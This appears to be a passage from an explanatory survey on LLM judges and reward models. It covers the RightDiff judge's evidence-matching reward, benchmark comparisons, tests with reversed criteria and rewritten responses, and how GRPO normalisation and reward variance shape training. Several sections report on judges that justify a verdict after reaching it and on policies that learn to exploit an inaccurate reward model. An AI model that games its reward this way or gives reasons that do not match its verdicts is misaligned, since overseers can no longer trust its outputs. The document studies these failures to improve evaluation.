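Another language model matches each of the judge's claims to at most one reference item, so one vague claim can't earn credit for several items. If there are n reference items, it considers only the judge's first n claims, so listing more doesn't help. It is instructed to give no credit for a claim that is false about the responses.

Suppose the reference list for the death cap pair has two items: the change from "can" to "cannot" and the criterion about safety. Four possible judgments would receive the following rewards, which are based on invented match scores.

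| First two claims | Verdict | Match scores | Reward for the verdict alone | Reward with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The changed word, then the safety criterion | right | 0.9 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A more cautious tone, then the changed word | right | 0 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 |
| A more cautious tone, then a difference in length | right | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The changed word, then the safety criterion | wrong | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

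For each pair, the judge writes eight judgments, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable. If all eight reach the right verdict, a reward based only on the verdict is the same for all of them and provides no training signal. The combined reward is still higher for the judgments that identified the right difference.

### Results, and a missing competitor

The table below gives accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench for the two judges and three of the models the researchers compared them with. JudgeLRM is another generative judge built on Qwen3 8B, and ArmoRM is a scalar reward model.

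| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RightDiff*, 8B | 86.1% | 76.1% | 73.1% | 75.9% | 63.2% | 92.4% |
| *RightDiff*, 4B | 84.8% | 74.1% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 60.3% | 91.0% |
| JudgeLRM, 8B | 82.2% | 74.4% | 54.2% | 86.4% | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 72.5% | 67.2% | 67.5% | 63.6% | 91.7% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 57.5% | 53.1% | 92.4% |

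The last four columns are the RM-Bench domains. The researchers claim that their judge surpasses all open-source reward models. Among the models they compared, their 8B judge has the highest score on RM-Bench and the highest average across the two benchmarks, but the claim fails on RewardBench, where ArmoRM scores 4.3 points higher. They also left out Skywork-Reward-V2, even though they cite it as the source of some of their training data. Its scalar model on the same Qwen3 8B base averages 82.6% on RM-Bench, and its best model reaches 96.0%.

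The Skywork models learned from 26 million pairs and the new judge from only 55,000, so this result doesn't show that writing a comparison is worse than producing a score. The written format may make much better use of each pair. A scalar reward model trained on the same 55,000 pairs would be the natural baseline, but the ablations don't include one.

The RM-Bench figures also average the easy, normal and hard comparisons. On the same average, the overall leader of 2024 scored 69.5% in chat, 3.6 points below the new 8B judge. Some or all of that gain could come from the instruction to ignore length and formatting rather than from better detection of errors. Accuracy on the normal comparisons would distinguish between the two explanations, but the researchers report only averages.

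The ablations give better evidence about the reward. They all use the 8B judge.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict without the right evidence | Differences listed per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Outcome and alignment added, not multiplied | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% | 3.8 |
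| No limit on the number of claims | 85.8% | 75.2% | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| No one-to-one matching | 85.5% | 74.5% | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Full method | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Rewarding the verdict alone raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style is a less reliable guide. The share of correct verdicts that lacked the right evidence nearly doubled. When the researchers removed the limit on claims, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair, although its prompt allows six.

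A second test used HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. The full method ranked 77.7% of pairs correctly and recovered 79.6% of the main reasons. A judge rewarded only for its verdict ranked 75.1% correctly and recovered 54.1% of the reasons. The gain in recovered reasons is partly a result of the setup, because the training rewards matching lists of this kind and a model from the same Qwen family turned the annotators' comments into the reference lists. The 2.6-point gain in accuracy doesn't have that weakness.

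### Reversing the criterion instead of the response

When a judge scores responses against written criteria, a one-word edit can reverse the meaning of a criterion as well as a response. For example, adding "not" after "must" in "The response must mention the side effects" reverses the requirement, and a judge that applies the criterion correctly should change its verdict.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for which clinicians wrote grading criteria. A small language model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to reverse its meaning, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The conversation and the response stayed the same. A single judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then decided whether the response met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

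The same judge's verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for responses written by Google's Gemma and 32.2% for responses written by Meta's Llama.

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Responses by Gemma | Responses by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not met | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Neither met | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Both met | 0.8% | 3.1% |

In nearly all the failures, the judge decided that the response met neither version of the criterion. Whether that is a mistake depends on how Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. Suppose the original requires a suitable drug and a correct starting dose. If the reversed version requires the response *not* to give these, every response meets exactly one of the two versions. If it requires an unsuitable drug or a wrong dose, a response that names no drug meets neither, and the judge is right both times. No response can meet both versions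 under either kind of reversal, and the judge decided that one did in at most 3.1% of cases. The headline figures may therefore overstate how often the judge missed the reversal, though a tendency to answer "not met" regardless of the criterion would produce the same pattern.

Bagaria and colleagues also ran a test closer to a one-word edit of a response. They kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one response to meet it and another to violate it. Across 493 such pairs, the judge got both right in 37.7%, got both wrong in 17.8% and gave both responses the same verdict in 44.4%. Coin flips would get both right 25% of the time. The judge accepted 59.4% of the responses meant to meet the criterion and 39.6% of those meant to violate it. Mistral-7B may have failed to write some of the responses as intended, but a 20-point gap is small for responses that should differ in the quality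 the judge is grading.

The judge in both tests was a small model from 2024 that saw one response at a time and answered yes or no. It had neither of the advantages described above, so the results apply more to language models used as graders than to judges that write a comparison.

Newer judges can also fail to follow a reversed instruction. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept every criterion but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same assessment under a different number. To allow for random variation, the researchers also had each judge repeat its scoring with the original numbers:

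effect of reversal = agreement between two identical runs − agreement after reversal

The reasoning is the same as for the normalised gap. On a collection of summaries, GPT-4o mini repeated its own score 90.1% of the time but gave the equivalent score after reversal only 65.2% of the time, a drop of 24.9 points. GPT-5.4 dropped about 4 points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them.

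### Rewritten responses and four judges

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research institute, tested larger judges using software that rewrites a response. The rewrite clearly violates the grading criteria but keeps the response's topic and overall structure, so a reliable judge should reverse its verdict. They applied this *label flip* to about ten responses from each of two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench. For AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, the software instead edited 16 agent transcripts to violate the criteria.

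The FORTRESS scores by judge follow from the published summary statistics, which fit only one set of values.

| Judge | FORTRESS, label flips | AgentHarm, edited transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not tested | 68.75% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 87.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 87.5% |

On HarmBench, the four judges scored between 53.3% and 80%, with an average of 63.3%. The average on FORTRESS was 50%, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. These edits changed much more than one word.

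The samples are too small to rank the judges. On ten responses, the gap between Claude's 70% and Gemini's 30% is four verdicts, which could easily arise by chance. Some labels may also be wrong. Turning a safe response into a violation requires a model to write something harmful, and Dev and colleagues report that safety guardrails interfered with this when GPT-4o edited the AgentHarm transcripts. People had to revise 14 of the 16 transcripts. The smaller GPT-4o mini rewrote the FORTRESS and HarmBench responses, and the researchers accepted its versions without changes. If some of those rewrites didn't violate the criteria, a judge that kept its verdict on them was correct. That could partly explain why most judges did so much better on AgentHarm, although the tasks also differ.

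### The price of a written comparison

The *RightDiff* judge can write up to 2,048 tokens for each comparison. The researchers ran every comparison twice, once with the responses in each order, because the order can affect the verdict. A scalar reward model needs 16 scores to pick the best of 16 answers. A knockout tournament needs 15 comparisons, or 30 with both orders, which could take up to about 61,000 tokens.

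A more expensive judge doesn't always give better verdicts. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average across all the tests that Dev and colleagues ran on FORTRESS and on HarmBench, though its output tokens cost about a fifteenth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

A judge that outputs only A or B also gives no reward gap, so a tester can't compute the normalised gap from its verdicts. The usual control for harmless rewording needs to change too, because the *RightDiff* judge may not declare an overall tie and must pick a winner even between "Penguins cannot fly" and "Penguins are unable to fly". A tester can instead compare each of these with "Penguins can fly" and check that the false response loses both times.

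Writing a comparison helps most when the judge has the necessary knowledge or can work it out, as it can with a calculation. JudgeLRM scores 10.5 points higher in mathematics than the *RightDiff* judge on the same base model, possibly because the examples that taught the *RightDiff* format came from a model instructed not to work out the answers. Giving the judge a search engine would address missing facts more directly, but would require more resources.

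### Reasons that don't match the verdict

A judge may settle on a winner first and then write a comparison to justify it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in a similar judge. When the judge was rewarded only for its final verdict, its accuracy at choosing the better response on HelpSteer3 rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but the accuracy of its verdicts on single criteria, which served as its reasons, fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

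Their remedy uses a second model that sees the two responses and one criterion, but not the judge's final choice. During training, the judge earns a reward for each criterion on which the two agree:

criterion reward = criteria with the same verdict / all criteria

A judge that prefers response A and awards it every criterion loses reward on every criterion where the second model finds a tie or a win for B. This penalty, together with guidance on which criteria to use, raised the accuracy of single verdicts to 65.75% and of final verdicts to 76.68%.

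A judge's written reasoning can also contradict its verdict. In early runs on AgentHarm, Dev and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning often disagreed with the score it returned, and they replaced that model with Claude Opus 4.5 for the benchmark. Anyone who reads the output can see this kind of mismatch, but it is harder to detect a judge that names the changed word correctly while basing its verdict on tone.

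The figures for right verdicts without the right evidence show whether the relevant difference appears in the judge's comparison, but not whether the verdict depends on it. To test this, one could stop the judge after its list of differences, swap the two quoted words so that the list attributes "expands" to the wrong response, and let the judge continue. If the verdict often switched to the other response, the judge would be using its list. If it almost never did, the judge would probably be basing its verdict directly on the responses, and the list would be a poor guide to its reasons.

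## Effects on choosing among answers and on training a model

When a reward model is used to choose between finished answers, a correct answer can be selected even if it scores only 0.01 higher than a copy with one word changed to reverse its meaning. The size of that gap relative to other score differences also matters when the scores are used to train a language model.

### Best-of-n uses only the order

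Best-of-n sampling keeps only the top-scoring answer, so multiplying every score by 100 or 0.01 would not change the choice. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model is therefore always optimal for best-of-n if it ranks every answer correctly, however small the gaps between its scores are.

A small lead is easily lost, though, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose that only one answer is right, and that each wrong answer independently has a 10% chance of gaining more from its style than it loses for its error. The right answer then beats a single wrong one 90% of the time, but it beats 15 wrong ones only 0.9^15 of the time, or 21%. A scorer with 90% pairwise accuracy could therefore choose a wrong answer from most groups of 16. It would do better if several of the 16 were right.

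### The cat scores as a training signal

Reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the answers, not just the winner's. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the language model writes several answers to one prompt. The algorithm converts each score into an *advantage*, which measures how far the answer is above or below the group's average. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalytic materials, gives the formula:

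A_k = (r_k − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's mean score and σ is its population standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages.

For the three cat answers from RM-Bench, μ is 4.537 and σ is 0.087.

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
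|---|---|---|---|
| "superposition" | 4.48 | −0.057 | −0.65 |
| "entanglement" | 4.47 | −0.067 | −0.76 |
| "entanglement" with the added phrase | 4.66 | +0.123 | +1.41 |

Training would discourage the correct answer almost as much as its wrong twin, and would encourage the longer error.

The effect on the key word is worse when all three advantages are counted than when only the first two are. All three answers start with the same words, and the advantages add up to zero, so training has no net effect on those words. At the next word, "superposition" appears once, with −0.65. "Entanglement" appears twice, with −0.76 and +1.41, which add up to +0.65. Training therefore makes "entanglement", the wrong word, more probable because it appears with the phrase that the scorer scores higher.

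A different sample could reverse this. Suppose the group also contained a longer "superposition" answer. Nobody reported its score, but 4.67 is one possible value. With that score, the advantages for "superposition" would add up to about +0.1 and those for "entanglement" to about −0.1. Training would slightly favour the right word, but the push toward the added phrase would be about 19 times as strong.

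A language model's answers to one prompt seldom differ by only a single word. They usually differ in length, layout and several claims, so their scores are more spread out. If the two short cat answers, whose scores differ by 0.01, were in a group with answers scoring 3.00 and 6.00, their advantages would be −0.01 and −0.02, and training would hardly change either. In a group of just those two, the advantages would be +1 and −1, and the same gap would have a full effect on training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference.

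### Dividing by the spread also enlarges noise

Dividing by the standard deviation may look like a remedy for small gaps, but it enlarges accidental differences by the same factor as real ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise, which gives:

σ² ≈ variance of quality + variance of noise

If the answers are about equally good, most of σ² is noise, and the division turns trivial differences into advantages of around 1. In the experiments, removing the division improved results when the scores were continuous and noisy, but made little difference when the rewards were noise-free.

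Suppose a one-word error lowers the average score by 0.01, but harmless differences in wording make the gap between the right and wrong answers' scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. If that variation follows a bell curve, the right answer in a group of two would score higher only 54% of the time. In the other 46% of groups, training would push equally hard toward the wrong answer.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that for larger groups, the minimum noise in a normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving every gap between rewards quadruples that minimum if nothing else changes. Some versions of the method avoid this problem by leaving out the division, but then small gaps produce small updates again.

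### Perfect ranking, slow training

Razin and colleagues explain why small gaps can slow training even when the ranking is perfect. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores of the answers a language model currently writes to a prompt. It can also be calculated from pairs of these answers:

reward variance = ½ · average of [R(x, y) − R(x, y′)]²

They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If every gap between rewards shrank to a hundredth of its size, the variance would fall by a factor of 10,000 and this minimum time would rise about 22-fold, though the actual slowdown could be greater. Best-of-n would still choose the same answers.

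A second proof shows that training a language model with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. The accurate model ranks the likely answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate one gives a single good answer a much higher score than the rest, which it ranks badly. This proof uses a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

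To test the theory on a real language model, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained five ordinary reward models on its preference labels and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's score gaps without changing its rankings. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each of the six and measured its progress by ArmoRM's original scores.

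| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM, original scores | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed version improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the ordinary reward models raised ArmoRM's scores faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

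After one pass, progress correlated with reward variance (0.83) and weakly and negatively with accuracy on Pythia's answers (−0.28). There were only six reward models, and the researchers had built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted progress best, with a correlation of 0.94.

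Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, true quality stops improving sooner and can fall, because the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. In another experiment, the publicly available reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of four. Its scores rose the most during training, but it didn't produce the best language models because it was inaccurate.

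High variance also doesn't guarantee that a reward model is sensitive to meaning, since gaps between equally good answers increase variance too. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all the scores left the results much the same, and they warn that it amplifies noise. They suggest training reward models to leave larger gaps between better and worse answers. Training on pairs in which a one-word edit makes one answer wrong could teach the models to leave such gaps when the meaning changes.

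### RM-Bench scores and trained models

If a benchmark measures something useful, reward models that score higher on it should produce better language models. Liu and colleagues tested this for RM-Bench with four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. Each reward model had been used to train the same 13-billion-parameter language model, Tulu 2, on the same data and with the same settings, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another reinforcement learning algorithm.

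Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench accuracy with the trained models' results in mathematics, code and safety, and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship. They call the RM-Bench correlation strong in their summary but moderate in their analysis.

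Both p-values are consistent with a calculation using 12 data points, one for each of four reward models in three subjects. But the three results from one reward model aren't independent, so the p-values understate the uncertainty. Even with 12 independent points, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, so these results can't establish which benchmark is the better predictor.

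Liu and colleagues used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety, and normal accuracy for code. Hard accuracy also depends on whether a reward model prefers elaborate or plain answers, so part of the correlation could come from differences in style bias.

In a separate best-of-n test, Tulu 2 generated several answers to programming and mathematics problems, and reward models with higher RM-Bench scores chose better answers. The test covered only these two tasks and one language model. Liu and colleagues also caution that their training result may not hold for other base models, algorithms or settings.

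### Larger studies from 2025 and 2026

Malik and colleagues tested the same link for RewardBench 2 on a much larger scale. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had not yet received any preference training. Average results on seven tasks correlated at 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. They used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave so many right answers that the choice among answers mattered little.

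They also used 17 reward models to train Tulu with PPO, and published these models' RM-Bench scores as well.

| Reward models | RM-Bench | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 65.9–69.1 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 66.1–67.3 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70.1–71.2 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
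| Three built on Tulu, with reversed preferences in their training data | 33.1–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns are averages over different sets of tasks, so figures can be compared only within a column. Before PPO, Tulu scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

The three reward models built on Llama had the highest RM-Bench scores and chose the best answers, but they hardly improved Tulu in training. In the published figures for all 17 reward models, RM-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.96 with best-of-16 results and 0.85 with PPO results. Without the three models trained on reversed preferences, the correlation with best-of-16 results is still 0.81, but the correlation with PPO results is −0.72. RM-Bench could therefore identify very bad reward models here, but among the others, those with higher scores usually led to worse training results.

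Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reward model and the language model having different origins. That would fit a third proof by Razin and colleagues, that the best reward model can depend on the language model being trained. A reward model may give widely different scores to one language model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Malik and colleagues didn't test whether low reward variance caused the poor results.

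Generative judges with similar accuracy can also produce different training results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which chose the preferred response in 74.1% and 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs. A smaller Qwen model kept improving when Qwen3-14B supplied the rewards. When RRM-32B supplied them, the smaller model's rewards also rose, but its test results collapsed.

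When RRM-32B reached the right verdict on HelpSteer3, its reasons did not match a reference explanation 59.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Across a small set of judges, ordinary accuracy correlated with the trained models' results at only 0.22 to 0.38. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons also matched raised the correlations to between 0.92 and 0.96. Google's Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and checked the matches, so the measure depends heavily on one model's judgment.

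*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also used 17 reward models to train models, but with GRPO. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' results, while the study's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* likewise reports that its own benchmark is more strongly linked to trained models' results than other benchmarks are. Researchers have some freedom in choosing the tasks and measures for such comparisons, so independent tests would be more convincing.

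### Where exact checks can replace a learned scorer

For some prompts, software can check the answer directly. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) describes GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. An answer wrong by one digit gets the same penalty as nonsense, and extra length or formatting does not raise the reward. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the group provides no training signal.

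An exact check can still miss small errors. Tests of the age-check program would miss `>` in place of `>=` unless they included someone exactly 18. Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem also misses mistakes in the reasoning.

Lai and colleagues argue that RLHF remains necessary for subjective tasks and others where software can't verify the answer. Advice, summaries and explanations can be worded well in many ways, and a one-word error may appear anywhere in them. A program that searched explanations of Schrödinger's cat for "superposition" would reject a good one that never used the term and accept one stating that the experiment does *not* illustrate superposition.
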